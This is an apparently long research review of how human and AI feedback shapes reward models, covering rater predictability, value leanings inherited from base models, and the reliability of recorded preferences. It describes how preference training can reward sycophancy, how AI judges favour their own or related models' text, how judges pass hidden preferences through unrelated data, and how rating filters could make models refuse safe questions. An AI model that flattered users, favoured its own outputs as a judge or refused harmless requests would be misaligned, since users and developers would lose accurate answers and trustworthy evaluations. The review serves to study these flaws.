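Prolific also tried to predict from the conversation alone which answer a person would pick. Its accuracy never got much above 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. An AI judge that read both answers side by side changed accuracy by about one point, even when it also saw the rater's past reasoning. Accuracy was the same for people whose votes the predictor had not learned from.

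Results on the PRISM dataset are similar. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on the pooled choices of 1,113 people predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 others. A model with less than a tenth as many parameters did only about three points worse. Like InstructGPT's 69.6%, these figures show that a reward model can learn something from one set of people that holds for others. InstructGPT used a different task, so comparing the figures doesn't show which raters were more predictable.

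The remaining third of the choices could be slips, changes of mind or stable personal tastes that the predictors missed. Prolific notes that a single factor explains 65% of the variation in people's ratings, which is a different measure from the predictors' 66% accuracy. Prolific suggests that the two figures match for a reason, but a useless factor would explain close to none of the variation, while a useless predictor would still be right half the time. Prolific plans to ask the same people to judge the same answers twice, which would help to separate slips from tastes.

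### Most votes for substance, and a reward for flattery

HUMAINE raters seem to have better judgement than critics of RLHF might expect. An AI judge scored each answer for how well it achieved the user's goal, how long it was and how sycophantic it was. Prolific found that votes for a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering were 2.5 times as common as votes for a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. Many votes were of neither kind. Prolific says surface features decided between 6.6% and about 9% of contests. If those are the votes of the second kind, the two kinds together make up less than a third of the total.

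Prolific also estimated how much each feature changes an answer's odds of winning. The first column of figures below pools all the votes, and the second adjusts for each AI model's overall quality. The last column applies the adjusted odds to a base model that is equally likely to give either of two answers that differ only by one standard deviation in that feature.

| Feature | Odds multiplied by, all votes pooled | Odds multiplied by, adjusted | Share of answers with more of the feature after training at β = 10 |
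|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 92% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 76% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 40% |

Raters can therefore care more about substance than about flattery and still teach a model to flatter. Sycophancy and substance were almost uncorrelated, so a model can gain one without giving up the other, and the highest-scoring answer is likely to be both useful and flattering. With a 12% increase in the odds, the more sycophantic of two otherwise equal answers is preferred only 53% of the time, but training enlarges that difference, just as it enlarges a preference for agreement with the user. With the pooled odds ratio of 1.33, the more sycophantic answer's share after training would be 95%.

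The pooled figure is higher than the adjusted one, which implies that models that win for other reasons also tend to be more sycophantic. Prolific says the pooled figure is too high because weak models happen to be sycophantic, but that would make it too low, since weak models lose more often. Whatever the cause, a developer who ignores which model wrote each answer will overestimate how much raters like flattery.

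Prolific did not train a model on these votes, so its warning about sycophancy is a prediction. In its data, newer models are no more sycophantic than older ones, perhaps because developers now correct for sycophancy. Voters slightly favoured shorter answers, but length had almost no effect, unlike in several older datasets.

### Training the same model on different people's choices

Researchers can see what raters contribute by training copies of one model on different people's choices. *BA-DPO* (2026) did this with planted biases. The researchers knew of no public dataset that identifies its raters and also contains answers with signs of gender or race, so they added signatures to the answers in an existing dataset and gave the raters known biases about names typical of women or of Black people. In every setting tested, models trained with DPO learned the biases that the raters shared.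 Models also learned real raters' shared preferences for length and formatting.

Recruiting more people of the same kind would not remove a shared bias, because the new raters would have it too. If flattery appeals to nearly everyone, changing the mix of nationalities won't help much, and the developer has to correct the scores or the instructions. If a preference belongs to one group, the mix matters, as in the example of answers A and B. Personal tastes mostly cancel out in a large pool, but they can still affect the results in one as small as InstructGPT's 40 raters or the few enthusiasts behind LAION's image scores.

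A demographic group is a rough guide to shared preferences, because its members often disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), raters scored how toxic a model's answers were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within each group was 0.38 for women, 0.38 for men, 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives, 0.44 for Black raters and 0.35 for white raters. A model trained on one group's average would misrepresent many of that group's members.

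PRISM is well suited to comparing groups because it records who gave each rating. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included census-matched samples of 300 each in Britain and the United States. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM to train a reward model for each country, then checks whether each model ranks survey answers as people in that country do. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses sortition, a lottery designed to produce a representative panel, to decide whose choices count in training. It then tests whether the resulting model behaves differently from models trained in the ordinary way on the full pool or on a representative American subset.

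These comparisons vary the conversations as well as the raters. PRISM participants had their own conversations, so people in different countries may have raised different subjects and seen different answers. Models trained on two groups' choices could then differ even if everyone judged by the same standards. HUMAINE has the same problem, because its participants also choose what to talk about. A cleaner experiment would show both groups the same pairs of answers and train one copy of the model on each group's choices.

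Describing a group in an existing reward model's prompt is easier than training a new model, but it seems to have little effect. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models differ in whose opinions they match on PRISM. It also tested whether adding details such as a person's income, religion or gender to the prompt would make two reward models choose stereotypes less often and unrelated text more often. Income had an effect in a few cases for one model, while religion and gender had no effect on either.

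One small student experiment tested whether a model picks up a country's opinions from people's choices about unrelated subjects. The students trained four copies of a model with half a billion parameters on PRISM choices from the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations on neutral topics. They then compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries. No copy was reliably closer to its own country, and the Chilean and Mexican copies were slightly further from theirs. This is only weak evidence that opinions don't transfer this way, because the model was tiny, each copy learned from only about 600 comparisons, and a model's answers to multiple-choice survey questions can change with the order of the options.

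## Values that come from the base model or from AI judges

The four copies in the student experiment may have stayed alike because they began as the same model. Reward models also have a starting point, usually a language model that has already learned about words such as "freedom" or "family" before any training on preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much of what it learned remains after that training.

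### Scoring every word as an answer

Their method comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). A reward model can score any answer, so the researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. The scores show which answers training would favour most and least.

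One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", with "wonder" and "hope" close behind. The Llama model scored "freedom" highest and also rated "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The lowest scores went to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma model, and mostly to fragments of computer code in the Llama model.

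Comparing one pair of models on one question proves little. Across all ten reward models in the earlier paper, the choice of base model explained about 27% of the variation in how closely their rankings agreed. But most of that effect disappeared after controlling for the models' ranks on the RewardBench leaderboard.

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues ran a more direct test on ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They wrote 54 versions of the question by varying the adjective, the ending (such as "of all time") and the request for a single word. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. To measure values, they used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. Its agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, and its communion words, such as "love" and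 "friends", concern relationships.

When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The two groups' averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random result from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

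The families overlap a good deal, more than the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" suggests. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so communion words, which are about relationships, outnumbered agency words in both families.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. The Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as the best thing and lower as the worst thing, which is consistent with valuing care more. But they ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher in both cases, which may mean only that they favour those words, whatever the question.

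### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they were built from should show it too. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model each gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the order again reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The pattern appeared both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the pre-trained versions, which had not been trained on raters' comparisons.

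They also compared the two models over the whole vocabulary. DPO relies on the fact that the ratio of a trained model's probabilities to its base model's reveals the score that training rewarded. The same algebra works for any two models, so one can treat Gemma as the base model and Llama as the trained one, then calculate which scores would have turned the first into the second. The plain ratio is unreliable for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted it by how likely the token is:

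score(y) = ½ × [p(y) + q(y)] × [log q(y) − log p(y)]

Here p(y) is Gemma's probability of answering y and q(y) is Llama's. If the probability of a word is 5% for Gemma and 50% for Llama, its score is 0.275 × 2.30, or 0.63. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a much larger ratio, but its score is almost zero. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and those ten words received the highest scores.

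Of the 85,517 tokens compared between the small Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" had the highest score (0.50) and "Love" had the second lowest (−0.39), just above a pair of asterisks used for formatting. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

A developer who builds both the language model and the reward model on Llama therefore counts Llama's leaning twice, once in the base model's probabilities and once in the reward scores. Suppose the base model produces "freedom" three times for every two times it produces "love", and the reward model has inherited a score gap of 0.2 in the same direction. At β = 10, training multiplies the odds by 7.4, and the share of "freedom" between the two words rises from 60% to 92%. This can happen even if no rater expressed a view on either word. The usual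 safeguard against a faulty reward model is to keep the trained model close to its base, but this does not correct the leaning already in the base model's probabilities.

### How much preference data it takes to change them

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama, using the same comparisons and settings, to see whether raters' choices could override the inherited difference. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed early. The Gemma version began to give higher scores to words like "choice" and lower scores to "neighbors", while the Llama version began to score "families" and "marriages" higher. The rankings settled about a third of the way through, but a gap remained.

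With subsets of a second collection, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the remaining gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000. The source of the comparisons made little difference. However, the 100,000 figure holds for one pair of small models and one pair of values. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than the Gemma version did. Its stronger preference for communion relative to the Llama version did not narrow during the Skywork run and persisted after 106,000 comparisons.

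The gap was also large in a pair of Gemma and Llama reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may preserve its values too. The original "Love" and "Freedom" models came from this team, so the best-known example comes from training that could make inheritance unusually strong.

Preference training may not change these values, because preference data contains little information about them. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions of Llama and Qwen models during training, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Fine-tuning on example answers had the strongest effect. Fine-tuning one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised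 its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same starting model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of AI-written examples, it became more supportive instead.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets and described the further changes as minimal. That slightly understates them, since their figures include a 20-point rise in supportive answers on climate change with standard reinforcement learning and a 27-point rise with a relative of DPO. The chosen and rejected answers in those datasets mostly took the same side and differed in style. But comparisons can change a model's values if the answers differ in values. When the researchers made artificial pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO changed the models' opinions a lot, while reinforcement learning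 with a penalty for leaving the base model hardly changed them.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of test. They had models choose what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained Qwen and Llama on two preference datasets with two methods, making eight combinations. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the Qwen models remained more informative than the Llama models whichever dataset they were trained on. But models trained on human comparisons from a dataset that stresses harmlessness gave more weight to kindness than models trained on AI-made comparisons that stress following instructions and truthfulness.

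### What one-word answers can show

Few people ask a chatbot for the greatest thing ever in one word, and raters seldom compare answers of that kind. The reward model has to extrapolate from longer answers, and its base model may matter most on questions that the comparisons don't cover. A reward model could inherit a strong preference on this question and still score answers to ordinary requests accurately. The method also leaves out any word that a model's vocabulary splits into several tokens. A search in the 2025 paper for high-scoring answers of several tokens found similar patterns, but those answers were strings optimised by an algorithm, not normal prose. Christian and colleagues also did not train a language model on the scores, so nobody knows how much a preference for "freedom" would change a chatbot's advice on a decision such as leaving a job.

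The exhaustive scores help find preferences that nobody intended. Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had ranked more than 7,300 things, people and ideas by choosing between pairs. Agreement was modest, with an average rank correlation of 0.29. The users ranked "Universe" first, and the reward models placed it around 320th. More worryingly, the users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models placed it 6,591st on average.

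The researchers suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in answers that raters rejected as unsafe. If so, raters who marked down hateful answers taught the reward models to mark down mentions of the groups those answers attacked. The models would then have learned a value from the raters' choices that the raters didn't hold. The base models could also have contributed, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

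Most of the reward models also scored common words higher than rare ones. Positive words are common in English, which could explain the effect for "the best thing". After the researchers adjusted for this, the effect remained clear in only two of the ten models for "the best thing", but in eight for "the worst thing". Some of a reward model's tendency to score familiar wording higher may therefore come from its base model and not from typicality bias in raters.

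### When a model makes the comparisons

AI judges often have written principles to apply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the switch from human raters to AI judges as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. The rest of the procedure stays the same, so any regular pattern in the judge's choices reaches the trained model as a rater's would.

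One such pattern is self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured it in eight models with a public collection of votes by chatbot users:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.52, whereas a judge that agreed with people equally often in both cases would score zero. In one example, where a user asked for a list of blue items, people preferred the answer that simply listed some, but GPT-4 preferred its own, which began by explaining that it could not see physical objects.

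The figure of 0.52 probably overstates the problem. People had preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so a judge that was unsure about a pair would often be right to guess that GPT-4's answer was better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this criticism of early measures generally. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) avoided the problem by using questions with answers that a program could check. Stronger models favoured themselves more, but their answers often were better. The harmful cases, in which a judge preferred its own wrong answer, were mostly on questions that the judge was bad at answering, and were less common when the judge reasoned at length before deciding. Not all judges favour themselves. In *UDA* (2025), the bias on one set of questions ranged from +90% for one judge to −38% for another, which rated its own answers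 lower than other judges did.

### Recognition or familiarity?

A judge could favour its own text because it recognises it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model was at identifying its own text, the more it preferred that text. Wataoka and colleagues propose a simpler cause, that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text in which they find each next word easy to predict. A model's own writing has low perplexity for that model. Most of the judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, to about the same extent whether or not the judges had written the answers themselves.

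Familiarity does not seem to fully explain why AI judges favor their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the answers that were easiest for each judge to predict. Self-preference was still 1.48 on programming problems, where 1 means none, but only 1.03 on medical questions. On the programming problems, it was strongest, at 1.88, for answers that the judge correctly identified as its own.

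Judges also favour text by other models. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models choosing between descriptions of products or research papers mostly picked the AI-written version over the human one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined those results and found a general preference for text by models, but no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. In a different setting, *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour models that learned from the judge's own output or from that of a model in the same family. Using a different judge from the model that wrote the training examples is therefore only a partial remedy, because the two may be related.

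### Does post-training change a judge's taste?

Training makes models write more predictably. If it also made them prefer predictable writing as judges, each generation of judges would reward the narrow writing of the previous one. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (September 2026) tested whether it does, using two open families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. For each family, they had a version from every stage of training write very short stories and then judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

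The table first shows how much easier each version's stories were for an outside model to predict than the pre-trained version's. The next column shows how strongly each version favoured the more predictable story, on average, when judging which of two was better. A negative figure means it favoured the less predictable one. The last two columns come from a basic competence test, in which the judge compared a story with the same words in random order.

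| Version | Change in how surprising its stories are | Lean towards the predictable story, in points | Picks the real story as "better" | Picks the real story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, pre-trained | – | 2.3 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, fine-tuned on examples | −9.2% | 1.9 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | −7.0% | 2.6 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | −7.7% | 2.8 | 98% | 48% |
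| Zephyr, pre-trained | – | −0.8 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, fine-tuned on examples | −24.9% | −0.8 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, after DPO (final) | −24.0% | −2.5 | 98% | 40% |

Training changed the writing far more than the judging. No trained judge's preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one point. These estimates are rough because there were only ten story prompts, and the true growth could be as high as about five points on the pairs that differed most.

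Training did change the judges in other ways. When asked which story was more creative, they became more likely to pick the longer one and more influenced by which story came first. Most of the trained judges could no longer tell a story from a scrambled version of it when asked about creativity, and the fine-tuned Zephyr model picked the scrambled version 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". The same judge did well when the question used "better", so changing one word in the instructions would give a developer very different preference data.

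The two stories in each pair came from different stages of training, so a judge that preferred later-stage stories for their quality would seem to prefer predictable ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs that differed only in predictability, but too many of the less predictable stories were incoherent. They also never gave the judges stories written by models from the judges' own families, so the study doesn't test for self-preference.

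### What AI feedback removes, passes on and adds

An AI judge doesn't get tired, run out of paid time or pick the worst answer out of spite, and it has no personal stake in a user's quarrel. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common summary, that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. That understates human bias, since people share a liking for flattery and attractive faces. But AI bias is a real danger, because a bias has more effect when the judge applies it consistently. If a language model starts by using bold type half the time, training at β = 2 on GPT-4 Turbo's 90% preference for it would raise that to 99%, while a 60% preference among people would raise it to 69%.

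Many human biases remain when AI judges replace human raters, because most AI judges have learned from raters' choices and all of them have learned from text that people wrote. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested models for 32 biases known from psychology, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". It fine-tuned two pre-trained models, each on its own examples and on the other's, and found that a model's pattern of biases depended more on its pre-training than on the fine-tuning examples. Replacing raters with an AI judge would not remove biases that the judge acquired in pre-training. Those biases would come from the many people who wrote the pre-training text instead of from a few paid raters.

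The judge then adds preferences that no rater had, including self-preference and the inherited leanings that Christian and colleagues found. Some of these can pass through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a small model wrote lists of numbers or made-up syllables, and a judge scored them. The judge was a copy of the same model, instructed or further trained to prefer one animal, such as elephants. Kim and Choi compared each trained model with a twin whose judge preferred another animal. In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the model developed a measurably stronger preference for its own judge's animal, although it had learned only from the scores for its meaningless lists.

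The effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of the successful versions the animal the model actually named hardly changed. The judge also scored each list by the probability it gave to that list, whereas most AI judges state a verdict. But Kim and Choi report that judges that preferred rude or harsh answers could affect a model's answers in the same way. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which is a reason to choose an unrelated judge, though that judge would bring the values of its own base model.

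Developers can also combine human and AI labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labelled two datasets and people relabelled a targeted 6–7% of the comparisons. Models trained on the combined labels won more often than models trained on AI labels alone or on a full set of human labels. The same amount of human effort worked less well on randomly chosen comparisons. The approach depends on finding the comparisons that the AI judge got wrong, which is hardest when the errors come from a preference that the judge applies to every comparison.

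## Testing whether recorded choices are preferences

Human labels can correct an AI judge only if they record people's preferences. A rating task requires an answer even from someone who has no view, and the preference data stores that answer in the same form as a considered one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have worked hard to learn from human choices but have done very little to check whether those choices are preferences. They sort recorded answers into four kinds.

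| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but must answer | One rater gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other |
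| Measurement artefact | The task, or a misreading of it, produces the answer | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

Unclear instructions can also distort the data, even when every rater is careful. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Their disagreement comes from the wording of the task, but it looks like a clash of values. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem, because each rater would give the same answer again. Developers would have to interview raters or compare how different groups respond to the same item.

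Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are concerned about judgements on matters such as harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

### What survey and choice research found

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their own earlier answers. Later survey research found that adding an "I don't know" option changes the results a great deal, which suggests that many people answer only because they feel expected to.

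Research on decisions supports the idea that people construct preferences when asked for them. In experiments from 1971, people chose option A over option B but gave B the higher value when asked to put a number on each. A developer who collects scores could therefore get the opposite result from one who collects comparisons, even with the same raters. One explanation is that people hold many considerations at once and answer from whichever come to mind.

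*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

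The swap came after the choice, so it can't show that the choice was arbitrary. The participants may have had a reason and then forgotten which text they had picked, since they couldn't see the two side by side. The experiment is better evidence against relying on written explanations, which some studies of raters use to encourage careful judgement or to find out what people value.

### Asking the same rater again

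A more direct test is to ask people the same question twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT questions, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They chose the same answer again 74% of the time when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight, but the samples are small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

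People who give the same answer 68% of the time when asked twice could be choosing in very different ways. If they pick their usual favourite 80% of the time in every comparison, two answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Answers will also match 68% of the time if people have firm views on 36% of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest. A model could reasonably learn the weak preferences in the first case, but the random choices in the second contain no information. Asking twice isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. Even a perfect predictor would be right about only 80% of the choices in the first case and 68% in the second, so Prolific's predictors may not have been poor even though they didn't get much above 66% on its own comparisons.

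Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, which contains 68,371 scored replies according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for cases where one rater had happened to score very similar material twice. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale, and 136 of 683 pairs (20%) did. Earlier drafts also reported that about 27% of raters had been inconsistent at least once, but that figure depends heavily on how many pairs each rater has, and a broader search raised it to 99%.

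Of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the 20% figure, 71 had replies that differed in some way, which could justify different scores. The finding that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs is harder to accept. It is close to the 55% that Ghafouri and colleagues found in a larger set of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. According to *PRISM-X*, participants scored up to four models' replies to their opening prompt and two replies at each later turn. Most of the 44,000 pairs are therefore probably different replies to one prompt, and raters who score those differently are doing what the task asks.

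The strictest test was limited to 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. Scores within a pair differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks were classified as non-attitudes.

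Some of these pairs may not record a change of mind. After the opening turn, both replies that a PRISM participant saw came from the same model, and short replies can come out identical. One of the 44 pairs was a reply in the middle of a conversation about slavery. The rater is unlikely to have had that conversation twice in the same words, so the two scores may have come from one screen that showed the same text twice and asked for a rating of each. PRISM's slider also hid its numbers, so raters could not have deliberately repeated an earlier score.

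### The same request in different words

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI model were, from 0 to 100. Ratings of similar requests were at least 15 points apart in 240 of 673 cases, or 36%. But all 673 cases come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the requests differ in ways that should affect the rating, such as how graphic a description of animal cruelty they ask for. The researchers judged the other three pairs to be equivalent.

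| Subject of the two requests | Average harm ratings | Raters whose two ratings were more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The app requests give the clearest evidence of unstable judgement. Their average ratings are almost the same, yet more than a fifth of raters changed their rating by over 30 points between them, some up and some down. The reactor requests are less clearly equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly and the other how to maximise power output. The second sounds more like a legitimate aim, and raters found it less harmful on average.

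In the four pairs that were not equivalent, 8% of responses rated the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a much more graphic version. Such answers are hard to explain as a preference, though a single researcher decided which request in each pair was worse.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

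There is a good case for removing choices that raters made at random. Wu trained reward models on comparisons after randomly reversing some of them. With 10% reversed, accuracy on a standard test fell by less than one point, so a developer would probably not notice. With half reversed, the comparisons contained no information about people's choices, yet the correlation between the models' scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Bad data can therefore strengthen a reward model's bias toward longer answers even if the raters never preferred them.

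Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of filtering on the harm ratings. They grouped the requests by topic and calculated, for each rater and topic,

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the topic / variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were picked at random

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points lower than the other half's. Removing highly inconsistent raters raised the average rating and changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The paper's abstract gives the rise as 13 points, but removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only 6.6 points, half the difference between the two groups.

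The new verdicts may not be better, because the ratio has a serious flaw: it can count careful judgment as inconsistency. Requests on one topic can range from harmless to dangerous. Someone who gives 90 to every question about self-injury has a low ratio and counts as consistent, while someone who gives 10 to a parent's question about warning signs and 95 to a request for instructions has a higher one. Filtering on this ratio could therefore remove people who read each request closely and keep those who react only to its topic. A model trained on the remaining ratings would then refuse more questions that only sound dangerous.

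The filter could also remove a point of view. Li and colleagues chose many borderline requests on purpose and treat disagreement about them as information. They found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, although raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that these traits barely predict inconsistency, so their filter would probably not exclude one demographic group much more than another. It would still exclude more of the people who saw less harm, whatever their group.

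A repeat test may also discard hard cases, because a person who sees good arguments on both sides may answer differently on different days, just like someone with no opinion. After its repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept 291 clear preferences from 673 choices that favoured one answer, and dropped the slight ones. Its reward model's accuracy of 72.8% applies only to those clear preferences. In Wu's experiments, reversing the closest 30% of comparisons nearly destroyed what the reward model learned, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Errors in close comparisons are therefore especially damaging, but discarding all close comparisons could remove much of what a reward model needs to learn.

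Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding only answers that appear to reflect no preference, and giving unstable ones less weight. They also suggest adding an "unsure" button so raters can report having no opinion. A basic repeat test would add about 500 judgements to a project with 10,000. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting improves the reward model.

### Biases that pass a repeat test

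A rater can be perfectly consistent and still biased, so removing inconsistent raters can make a bias in the data much stronger. Suppose that 20 of 100 raters always choose the longer answer, while the other 80 have no opinion and toss a coin. Together they choose the longer answer 60% of the time. A strict repeat test would remove only the 80 who answered at random, and the remaining raters would choose the longer answer 100% of the time.

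Checking whether raters agree with one another has the same weakness. The selectors at St George's consistently penalised foreign names, so they would have passed either test.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could create a shared bias of this kind. Raters under long-term strain might come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If strain shifted most raters' choices in the same direction, collecting more ratings would not remove the bias. Suppose rested raters choose the validating answer half the time, strained raters choose it 60% of the time, and half the work is done under strain. Raters then choose the validating answer 55% of the time overall. A model that started out equally likely to give either answer would, after training at β = 10, give the validating one 88% of the time.

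A repeat test under the same conditions would not reveal this, because the raters would be strained both times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they have no data yet. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and that much less is known about people who compare answers.

### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

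Finding a stable bias requires other evidence of what counts as a mistake. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) get it from an AI judge in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

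The judge reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability, D, that a bias influenced the choice. A formula turns D into a reliability, c, which then enters the Bradley–Terry model:

c = σ(k × (t − D))

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(c × (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

The threshold t sets how suspicious a choice must look to lose half its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around that point. (Horter and colleagues write β for c, but this β is unrelated to optimisation strength.) With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 has a reliability of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 has a reliability of 0.02. While the two answers' scores are equal, a comparison's effect on training is proportional to c, so three choices with D = 0.9 together have about 5% of the effect of one with D = 0.1.

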